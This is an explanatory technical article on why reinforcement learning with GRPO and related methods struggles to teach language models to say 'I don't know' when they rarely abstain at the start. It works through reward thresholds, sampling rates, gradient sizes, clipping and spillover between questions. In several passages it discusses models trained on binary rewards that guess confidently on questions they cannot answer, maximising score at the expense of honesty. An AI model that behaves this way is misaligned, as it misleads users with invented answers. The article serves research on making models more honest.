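# Why reinforcement learning often fails to teach a language model to say "I don't know" when it rarely says it

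## How reinforcement learning treats answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In one common variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's final answer by checking it against a known solution. This variant suits mathematics, code and factual questions, where a correct answer exists.

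Models trained this way often answer questions they have no good basis for answering. A natural remedy is to give an abstention, a response such as "I don't know" that declines to answer, a higher reward than a wrong answer. This works in some experiments, but in others the trained model keeps answering every hard question even though the reward favours abstaining on them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports one such run, on mathematics problems, in which abstention stayed at zero. Following a single question through one step of training shows how this can happen.

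### One question, eight responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This distribution is called the policy, and training changes it by adjusting the model's weights. During reinforcement learning (RL), the training program samples responses, called rollouts, from the policy, and each rollout gets a reward.

Suppose the question is about the year of a little-known treaty and the program draws eight rollouts. Two give the right year, five give wrong years, and one is "I don't know". The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A reward of 0 is a poor result on an easy question, where most rollouts earn +1, but a good result on a hard one. RL methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that question. The reward minus the baseline is the rollout's advantage.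 A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second neural network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and takes as its baseline the average reward of the rollouts for the same question. It also divides by their standard deviation:

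advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the treaty example, the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.60 and each wrong answer gets −0.73. The abstention gets +0.44, so the update makes "I don't know" more likely on this question. Its reward is zero, but the other rollouts average less than zero. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean would be +0.375 and the same abstention would get −0.44. In general, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when its reward exceeds the average reward of the answers in its group.

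GRPO compares each response only with the others sampled for the same prompt, so practitioners often sample many more responses per prompt than they do for other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while Jha and colleagues used eight.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. It also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further that way no longer improves the objective. Many implementations add a KL anchor, which penalises the model for moving away from the one RL started from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much their probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* put this penalty directly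 into the training objective, with a weight of 0.04, and so left the advantages unchanged. If the model hardly ever abstained at the start, the anchor pulls it back towards hardly ever abstaining. The anchor is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematical reasoning, leaves it out.

### Binary and ternary rewards

The treaty example used a reward with three values, but most RL on verifiable questions uses a binary reward, which gives abstentions the same score as errors. Some developers set the two values to 1 and 0, others to +1 and −1. The choice makes no difference under GRPO, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the treaty example, either version gives the two correct answers an advantage of +1.73 and the other six rollouts, including "I don't know", an advantage of −0.58. The abstention therefore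 becomes less likely, whereas the three-valued reward made it more likely.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares binary and ternary rewards on a still smaller group of one abstention and one false answer. Under the binary reward both get −1, so training on this group does not favor admitting ignorance over inventing an answer. The ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the abstention scores higher than the false answer.

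They also sorted the groups that arose in training by what they contained. In groups made up only of abstentions and wrong answers, the share of abstentions rose over the course of training with the ternary reward. In groups that held abstentions and at least one correct answer, it fell. So a fixed reward of 0 can push in opposite directions on different questions, and this is what makes selective abstention learnable at all. (By the arithmetic above, one correct answer is not quite enough to turn the push against abstaining. The treaty group had two, and its abstention still gained.)

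### When abstaining pays

How unsure must a model be before abstaining earns more than answering? Let p be the probability that an answer to the question is correct. For a policy in training, p is simply the share of its answers to that question that turn out right, whatever confidence the model might express in words. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one b and an abstention s, answering earns p·a + (1 − p)·b on average. That exceeds s when

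p > (s − b) / (a − b)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering pays more than abstaining.

Researchers have mostly written the ternary reward in one of two ways. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, and vary λ. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, which they suggest for homework help, and a penalty of 100 puts it just above 99%, which they suggest for medical diagnosis. Jha and colleagues instead fix the reward for an error at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, r_abs, which makes the threshold (1 + r_abs)/2. The table gives the threshold for four of the values they tried, along with the penalty λ that would produce the same threshold in the first notation.

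| Reward for abstaining (r_abs) | Answering threshold | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.86 |

If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. This is more than abstaining earns when r_abs is −0.5 but less than it earns when r_abs is −0.25, so a modest change in r_abs reverses which behaviour earns more. Training can therefore favour abstaining even when r_abs is negative, provided that answering earns even less on average.

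Adding 0.5 to rewards of +1, −0.5 and −1 and then dividing by 1.5 gives +1, 0 and −1/3. GRPO cancels this kind of shift and rescaling, so any two ternary rewards with the same threshold produce the same advantages. The advantages can differ when the reward also includes a term for something else, such as correct formatting, or when the developer drops the division by the standard deviation, as some variants of GRPO do.

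The threshold is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. In the simplest form of the rule, given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system rejects an input whenever the most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c. For a ternary reward, c is the loss from abstaining instead of answering correctly, divided by the loss from answering wrongly instead of correctly. If the rewards are +1 for a correct answer, −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, c is 1.25/2 = 0.625, and 1 − c is the 0.375 in the table. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extended the rule to cases where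 some errors or rejections have larger losses than others, and noted that the losses are partly redundant, since different sets of them can lead to identical decisions.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the small field that Chow's paper founded. It describes a trade-off faced by any system that can decline to predict. Declining more inputs makes the remaining predictions more accurate but leaves fewer of them, and the threshold determines the balance.

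Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, used a ternary reward to train a question-answering system with RL. The system was a small network that moved step by step through a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by relations, to find the answer. They found that if "no answer" earned the same reward as a correct answer, the system learned to give no answer every time. This follows from the formula, since the threshold is 100% when s equals a. After searching over reward values, they settled on +10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at only about 1%.

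Even with this low threshold, the system declined more than 40% of the questions in a public dataset. The share of its answers that were correct rose from about 25% to 40%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by only 1.3 percentage points. These figures imply that an ordinary system would have got roughly 3% of the declined questions right. Most of the declined questions were therefore ones the system had little chance of answering correctly, which helps explain why such a low threshold still led to many abstentions.

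### Two reasons a model may never abstain

The threshold helps distinguish two failures that look the same from outside. In an incentive failure, the model does not learn to abstain because the reward does not favour abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of this failure. It compares language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a student who wants marks should never leave a blank. The paper shows formally that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer is right.

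Their target is chiefly the benchmarks on which developers compete. Of ten popular ones that they examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit, and the tenth gave partial credit under a rubric that might still rank it below an answer with false statements in it. The arithmetic carries over directly to a binary reward in training. Their proposed correction is a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, stated openly in the question, which makes t the answering threshold. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

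Telling a trained model that errors will be penalized seems to have little effect on its behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for an error and none for saying "I don't know". The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. The incentive probably has to be present during training to work.

A ternary reward can also fail to give a model an incentive to abstain if its values are wrong. Jha and colleagues trained two small models on medical questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. Before RL, the models chose that option 6.6% and 7.3% of the time, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. After training with r_abs at −0.5, both chose it 0% of the time on a test set of around 100 questions. This is unsurprising because the threshold at −0.5 is 25%,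 as the table shows, and a blind guess among four answers is also right 25% of the time. Abstaining could therefore earn more reward than answering only on questions where the model did worse than chance.

RL can teach abstention when the incentive is right. In one test by Wei and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Training with a ternary reward reduced its false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. The remaining share, roughly the abstentions, rose from about 8% to 24%. This model, too, occasionally abstained before RL began.

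In an exploration failure, the reward favours abstaining, but the model samples abstentions too rarely for training to reinforce them. The risk of this failure depends on the starting rate, the share of rollouts that show a behaviour before RL begins. Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" move at every point in the graph, so their untrained network, choosing among a limited number of moves, would presumably have tried it often. A language model instead chooses among all the strings of text it could produce, and earlier training may have left "I don't know" with almost no probability, even when the prompt permits it.

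*DeepSeekMath* reports a related result. RL made the model's most frequent answer to a mathematics problem correct more often, but it did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of several sampled answers was correct. The paper tentatively suggests that RL had mostly raised the probability of good responses the model was already producing, without improving its underlying abilities. RL cannot raise the probability of an abstention in this way if none ever appears among the samples.

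If all eight rollouts for the treaty question give a year, two of them right and six wrong, the mean reward is −0.5. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, the same as with a binary reward. The value of r_abs does not enter the calculation because no rollout abstains. Raising it from −0.25 to 0.3 would move the answering threshold from 37.5% to 65% but leave all eight advantages unchanged.

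## From a rare sample to a small update

How often a group contains no abstention at all depends on the policy and on the size of the group. If the policy abstains with probability p and the training program draws G rollouts independently, the number of abstentions follows a binomial distribution with mean Gp, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes for responses in general. All G rollouts are answers with probability (1 − p)^G, so at least one abstention appears with probability

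1 − (1 − p)^G

Starting abstention rates vary widely across experiments with abstention rewards; two examples are 0.03% and 6.6%. With eight rollouts per question, the chance of at least one abstention is about 0.24% at the lower rate, or one group in 417, and 42% at the higher rate. At the lower rate, using 64 rollouts, as *DeepSeekMath* did, would raise the chance only to 1.9%, and an even chance would take about 2,310 rollouts for a single question.

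A starting rate is usually an average over many questions, and p can be far lower on some of them. Suppose a model abstains 65.1% of the time on a tenth of the questions, perhaps because they obviously lack some necessary information, and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Its average is again 6.6%, but only about 11% of its groups of eight would contain an abstention, and nearly all of those would come from the questions on which it already abstains most of the time. On the other nine-tenths of the questions, only 0.8% of groups would contain one. For a given average rate, variation between questions always reduces the share of groups with an abstention, because each increase in p adds less to the chance of seeing one than the increase before it.

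*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that reflects this unevenness. The measure, called response coverage, is the average over all prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives an optimal response. For each prompt, 1/p is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so lower coverage is better. If abstaining were the best response to every question, a model that abstained 6.6% of the time on each would have a coverage of about 15. The uneven model would have a coverage of about 900, even though its average rate is the same.

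### The expected update

Rare sampling also makes the average update small. To see by how much, reduce the policy's choice on one question to a single number v, the log-odds of abstaining, so that p = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Let Δ be the average reward for abstaining minus the average reward for answering. The expected reward is then the average reward for answering plus pΔ, and its gradient with respect to v is

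p(1 − p)Δ

At p = 0.0003 this is about 0.0003Δ, and at p = 0.066 it is about 0.062Δ, which is 206 times larger.

A small p slows learning twice. It makes the change in v small, and it also makes p respond weakly to any change in v, because p changes by only p(1 − p) per unit of v. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training takes infinitely many tiny steps, a learning rate of η gives

dv/dt = ηΔ p(1 − p)

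dp/dt = ηΔ p²(1 − p)²

The time to get from a starting rate p₀ to 1/2 is the integral of 1/(p²(1 − p)²) between those points, divided by ηΔ. The integrand splits into 1/p² + 1/(1 − p)² + 2/p + 2/(1 − p), and integrating each term gives

T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (ηΔ)

The bracket is about 3,349 for p₀ = 0.0003 and 19.4 for p₀ = 0.066, so the model with the lower starting rate takes about 173 times as long. For small p₀, almost all of the time comes from the first term, 1/p₀. Half of the 3,349 units pass before p doubles to 0.06%, so someone watching the training curve would see a long flat line and might reasonably stop the run.

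The reward for abstaining, r_abs, affects the time only through Δ. On a question the model never gets right, answering earns −1, so raising r_abs from −0.25 to 0.3 raises Δ from 0.75 to 1.3. That shortens the time by a factor of 1.7, which is small compared with 173.

This calculation treats abstaining as one option with one logit (here, the log-odds v), although a model can decline in many wordings. It uses the exact expected gradient, so it ignores sampling noise. Its two most important assumptions are that training on one question does not affect any other, and that Δ stays constant while training changes everything else about the policy.

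*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same p(1 − p) gradient for a policy with two actions and compares it with supervised learning. A supervised learner is given the right action and raises the logarithm of its probability, which has a gradient of 1 − p, close to 1 when p is tiny. RL has the extra factor of p because the learner generates its own training data. Repeating the integration without that factor, and with Δ set to 1, gives brackets of about 9.1 for p₀ = 0.0003 and 3.6 for p₀ = 0.066, so the rarer behaviour takes only about two and a half times as long.

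### When there are more than two responses

A real policy chooses among many responses. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed a policy with a separate logit for each action, turned into probabilities by the softmax function. When there is only one situation to learn about, the gradient for an action's logit is

probability of the action × (its reward − the policy's mean reward)

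Suppose the policy gives the right year for the treaty 25% of the time, gives a wrong one almost 75% of the time, and abstains 0.03% of the time. The rewards are +1, −1 and 0 respectively, so the mean reward is about −0.5. The gradient on the logit for abstaining is 0.0003 × 0.5 = 0.00015, and on the logit for the right year it is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Both logits rise, but the one for the right year rises 2,500 times as fast.

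So Δ changes during training. As the model gives the right year more often, the average reward for answering rises, and once more than half of its answers are right, answering earns more reward than abstaining on this question. If abstentions are rare enough, the model may not sample a single one before this happens. It will then have learned when the treaty was signed, but not to abstain on other questions that it finds equally hard.

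Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, this kind of policy always reaches the best action eventually. After t steps, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is 0.0003, 1/c² is about 11 million. This is only an upper bound, but one of their examples shows that the starting probabilities can greatly affect how long training takes. They gave three actions rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy came close to the best one within 100 iterations when the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, the policy first moved towards the second-best action, the probability of the best action fell, and the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to recover.

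Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Suppose a policy nearly always takes a mediocre action. Any worse actions it occasionally tries lower the mean reward, giving the mediocre action a positive advantage. Its logit then grows at almost full strength, while the best action's logit grows in proportion to its tiny probability. Something similar could happen with abstention if the reward also deducted points for bad formatting. A neatly formatted wrong answer would score above average and become more likely, while the probability of abstaining, which scores higher still, would hardly change. In the worst cases, escape takes exponentially long, which the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes to the best action's near-zero probability.

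### Small differences in reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, extended this analysis to language models. They proved that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on the network. If nearly all of the model's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is the worst possible. For example, if the model abstains on a hard question 0.03% of the time and otherwise answers wrongly, with r_abs at −0.25, the standard deviation is only 0.013.

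They looked for this effect by using PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by today's standards, on GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Two of these were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and ToTTo, which asks for a description of a table. On these two, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and the change in its average reward during training was 0.48 and 0.46 with RL, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 with supervised training. RL had therefore mostly changed the average reward on prompts where the model's responses already differed in reward.

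Either poor sampling or small gradients could explain this result. To tell which, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their predictions over several randomly chosen labels for each example. They then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not one the classifier had learned to give. On these examples, RL failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even though it didn't need to explore, while supervised training got there quickly. A larger sample makes the gradient estimate more accurate, but it does not remove the delay by itself, because the exact gradient is also tiny.

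They proved that, for a simplified linear model, RL training time grows at least as fast as 1/(standard deviation)², while supervised training time grows at most with the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). This agrees with the escape times above. With two possible rewards a distance Δ apart, the squared standard deviation is Δ²p(1 − p), so its reciprocal grows like 1/p.

Raising the learning rate doesn't make up for small gradients on some prompts, because it also enlarges the updates from all the others, and the neglected prompts remain a negligible part of the total. On NarrativeQA, the default settings gave a training reward of 0.101, and learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher gave between 0.012 and 0.053. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't correct the imbalance either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and not of each prompt. Sampling at a higher temperature, which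 makes responses more random, did not help, and neither did a bonus for randomness. Training on supervised examples before RL raised the reward to 0.537. With only 1% of the example prompts and 40% of the steps in that supervised phase, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full version.

### What GRPO does with one abstention

GRPO's division by the standard deviation might seem to cure the problem of small variation. Consider a group of one abstention and seven wrong answers, and let d be the difference between their rewards. The group's mean lies d/8 above the reward for a wrong answer, and the standard deviation is d√7/8. The advantage of the abstention is therefore

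(7d/8) / (d√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. The difference d cancels, so the abstention gets 2.65 whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.9. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved the counterpart for a single answer among abstentions, whose advantage is +√(G − 1) or −√(G − 1) regardless of the size of the reward.

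An advantage of 2.65 is large. In the treaty group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and an abstention, each correct answer got only 1.60. But the average update depends on how often an abstention occurs as well as on the size of the update when it does. If a group contains k abstentions and 8 − k wrong answers, its gradient on v, averaged over the eight rollouts, is √(k(8 − k))/8, or 0.33 for one abstention, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for four. With no abstentions it is zero, because identical rewards give every rollout an advantage of zero. At p = 0.0003, more than 99.7% of the groups on such a question have no effect. The average gradient over all groups is about 0.0008, compared with 0.15 at p = 0.066.

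GRPO helps a little. Its average push of 0.0008 is about 3.5 times what the plain gradient gives with r_abs at −0.25. But this gain is a constant factor, and the average push at the higher starting rate is still about 190 times larger. The analysis by Che and colleagues, with abstaining and answering swapped, shows that in general the expected push is proportional to p when p is well below 1/G (12.5% for groups of eight), just as it is without the division. Above that level, it grows with √p.

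Abstentions should become less likely on questions that the model can often answer, and they do. For example, a group might contain one abstention, four correct answers and three wrong ones, with rewards of −0.25, 1 and −1 respectively. The mean reward is about 0.094 and the standard deviation about 0.935, so the abstention gets an advantage of about −0.37. Of the seven answers, 57% are correct, well above the answering threshold of 37.5%.

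With so few rollouts, though, chance can also push an abstention in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time, which is below the threshold, so abstaining has a higher average reward than answering. If one of eight rollouts is an abstention, it still gets a negative advantage whenever three or more of the seven answers are right, which happens about 35% of the time. These errors average out over hundreds of abstentions, but a model that abstains only a handful of times in a whole run may happen to have several of them penalised.

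### Why clipping affects rare tokens more

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that produced the rollouts, and clipping can take effect. For a token with a positive advantage, clipping caps the ratio of its new probability to its old one at 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

The limit is a proportion of the token's current probability, so it leaves a common token far more room to rise than a rare one. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. *DCPO* (2025) notes that, in general, the absolute room for change shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. If the first word of an abstention has a probability of 0.0003, it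 can rise only to 0.00036.

Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) compared one update per batch of 32 with 16 updates per batch of 512, each on a set of 32. With 16 updates, clipping affected about 1.8 tokens in 10,000 near the start of a response and 2.8 near the end. These shares are small, but rare tokens can be prominent among those affected. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in the base model, and that clipping tended to exclude them from every update after the first. Such words often mark the point where a chain of reasoning changes direction. The first word of an abstention is probably a similar turning point, since a model that has written "I don't" is fairly likely to continue with "know".

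Clipping explains only part of the delay. If each batch raised the probability of abstaining by the full 20%, going from 0.03% to 50% would take 41 batches, and going from 6.6% to 50% would take 12. (Updates to other tokens can sometimes carry a probability past the 20% limit.) Clipping alone would therefore make the rarer behaviour take about three and a half times as long to learn, or about 30 more batches. The bigger obstacle is that a batch without abstentions does not raise the probability at all. With 64 questions and eight rollouts for each, a model that abstains 0.03% of the time produces an abstention in only about one batch in seven.

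The optimiser may add to the difficulty. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, even though its objective does not inherently favour likely ones. The paper tentatively attributes this to biases in the optimiser. Several remedies change the clipping limits or the group size.

### How the base model limits what RL can learn

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied a simplified language model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability α, the number of rewards a policy-gradient method must collect grows in proportion to 1/α. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. For the two starting rates used here, 1/α is about 3,333 and 15.

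Their result is much worse for responses that the base model is no more likely to produce than random text, because the number of rewards needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response unless a second model checks each token as it appears. Abstentions are short, and a model that writes fluent English gives them at least some probability on most questions, so the 1/α result probably applies.

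A good starting rate is not always enough. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, makes it exponentially rare before eventually recovering it. The average reward rises throughout, so the reward curve gives no warning. They call this coverage collapse. It occurs even with exact gradients, and a KL anchor to the base model does not solve the problem. A strong anchor keeps the best response from becoming so rare, but it also holds the policy close to the base model and far from the best policy. An anchor weak enough to let the policy come close to the best one is also weak enough to let the best response nearly disappear along the way. (Che and colleagues identified a further weakness of the anchor, specific to abstention.)

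Huang and colleagues also proved that variants of PPO and GRPO avoid the collapse if the developer periodically resets the anchor to the current policy. Their guarantee for one such variant still requires a number of samples proportional to the base model's response coverage, and hence to an average of 1/p. An idealised method that solved each stage exactly would depend only on the logarithm of the coverage, which is 8.1 if the rate is 0.03% on every question and 2.7 if it is 6.6%.

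In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the starting rate directly. They rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation, and penalized length. The table shows how often four models produced the quotation before and after RL, and the bracket from the escape-time formula for each starting rate.

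| Model | Before RL | After RL | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 218 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | no finite value |

The most successful model showed no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation. If the formula held exactly and those 40 steps were the first model's escape time, the next two models would need about 260 and 390 steps. On this reading, they could have learned the quotation too, but training ended too soon.

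The models differ in size as well as in starting rate, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate within each model. Supervised examples raised it to 14.0% in Qwen3-1.7B and 8.0% in Qwen2-1.5B, and RL then raised it to 98.7% and 92.5% in these small models. When Qwen2-7B was trained until the quotation no longer appeared, RL left the rate at 0.00%. This is good evidence that the starting rate itself made the difference.

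However, there is no universal rate above which RL succeeds. On a competition mathematics problem that a model solved 3.92% of the time, slightly above the rate at which Qwen2-7B succeeded, RL that rewarded only the right final answer raised the model's success rate to just 10.2%. Rewarding intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. Partial credit can lead a model towards a response that it rarely completes. It is less clear what would earn partial credit for abstaining, although a hedged answer might.

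### When questions affect one another

The escape-time formula treats each question separately, but all questions share the same network. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out how this sharing affects GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For a choice between two verdicts, the expected push from a group of n rollouts is (n − 1)p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, or n − 1 times the expression derived above. The push also changes the model's behaviour on other questions, to the extent that their gradients point in a similar direction to this question's.

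This spillover can be large. In one experiment, two models learned to judge whether programs were correct. Calling a program buggy earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, while calling a program correct earned a reward whether or not it was. When calling a buggy program buggy initially earned three times as much on average as calling it correct, the models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, although calling a correct program buggy never earned them anything. Abstention could spread in the same way, from a few questions on which the model already abstains to many on which it almost never does.

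Spillover can also work against abstention. Schaul and colleagues analysed two situations that call for opposite actions and share one parameter, a general leaning towards one action or the other. Let the first be a hard question on which the model should abstain, and does so with probability p, and the second an easy question on which it should answer, and does so with probability q. Training on both changes p at a rate proportional to

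2p²(1 − p)² − p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

The first term is the push from the hard question, and the second is the interference from the easy one. With p at 0.0003 and q at 0.95, the second term is about 80 times the first, so the model learns to abstain on the hard question even less often. Abstaining on the hard question starts to become more common only once the model answers the easy question more than 99.94% of the time.

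## How training on answers removes the abstentions a model starts with

A developer who decides to reward abstention usually starts with a model that has already been trained. That training has often rewarded only correct answers, so the model may hardly abstain by then. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a widely used open model, on short factual questions in a setting that allowed it to abstain. The model rarely did, even on questions it got wrong, but it did abstain sometimes. After RL with a reward that gave abstentions the same score as correct answers, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test set and 27.5% in another.

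### A binary reward never favours an abstention

Suppose that eight rollouts on a very hard question consist of one abstention and seven wrong answers. Under a binary reward of 1 and 0, all eight score 0, so every advantage is zero and the group changes nothing. On an easier question, the eight might be one abstention, four correct answers and three wrong ones. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1, while the abstention gets −1, like the errors. No mixture gives an abstention a positive advantage. If m of the G rollouts are correct, each of the others gets

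−√(m / (G − m))

which is −0.38 for one correct answer in eight and −2.65 for seven. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the binary reward as failing to supervise abstention. That fits the first group, but it is too mild for the second, where the reward actively discourages abstaining.

If q is the share of the model's answers to a question that are correct, abstaining earns q less than answering on average. The gradient derived earlier then gives an average gradient of −p(1 − p)q on the log-odds of abstaining, where p is the probability of abstaining. The escape-time formula, applied in reverse, gives the time p takes to fall. In units of 1/(ηq), a fall from 50% to 6.6% takes 19.4, and a further fall to 0.03% takes about 3,329. A binary reward therefore removes common abstentions quickly and rare ones very slowly.

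On questions that the model never gets right, q is zero and there is no direct push. These questions matter a great deal for abstention. *KARL* (2026), which also tracks abstentions under a binary reward, found that with a three-valued reward, groups made up only of abstentions and errors dominate among those that influence abstention learning. Under a binary reward, these groups provide no training signal.

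Two indirect effects make a model trained with a binary reward less likely to keep abstaining on questions it has no chance of getting right. Without them, the model would learn to answer what it knows and would keep those abstentions.

### Spillover from answerable questions

Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, training it not to abstain on answerable questions can also make it abstain less on unanswerable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in a model that judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. They divided the average inner product of the gradients for questions with opposite right answers by the average for questions with the same right answer, and got 1.03. A ratio near 1 means that an update shifts the model's verdict on all the questions almost equally.

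Their questions came in nearly identical pairs that differed in one part of one rule, which probably made the coupling unusually strong. Answerable and unanswerable questions often differ more than that, but a question about an obscure treaty can look almost the same as one about a treaty that never existed.

One of their runs on judging programs shows how far spillover can go when training includes only one kind of question. They trained a model on buggy programs alone. After ten steps it called 92% of unseen buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct programs. But by step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80% before RL. This was a single run, but ordinary RL on verifiable questions has a similar imbalance. Every training question has a known answer, so abstaining is never the right response, just as "correct" was never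 the right verdict in that run's training set.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such spillover. It isolates the part of an update that depends on how similar the model's internal features are in two contexts. If the inner products of these features are never negative, this part of a rewarded update favours the sampled token over every other token in other contexts too. Rewarding an answer that opens with "The treaty was signed in" would therefore make the same opening more likely on questions about other treaties, including imaginary ones. Penalising the first word of an abstention would similarly make that word less likely on other questions.

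Spillover can also suppress rare abstentions faster than the direct push does, because the direct push on a question weakens as abstentions on that question become rarer, but a push from other questions need not. If a question starts with an abstention rate of 6.6% and other questions keep the push on its log-odds at the size the direct push would have at that rate, the abstention rate would fall to 0.03% in about 89 of the units used above, compared with 3,329 for the direct push alone. The other questions can keep up this push only if they still produce some abstentions alongside correct answers, or still reinforce features that favour answering. On a question the model never gets right, a binary reward provides no opposing push.

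### How unsampled responses lose probability

The second effect does not depend on the questions being similar. Probabilities sum to one, so an update that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely, and these can include responses the training program never sampled. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* applies this reasoning to correct solutions under GRPO. Common solutions receive larger expected updates, while rare ones go unsampled and lose probability, so the gap widens with each step.

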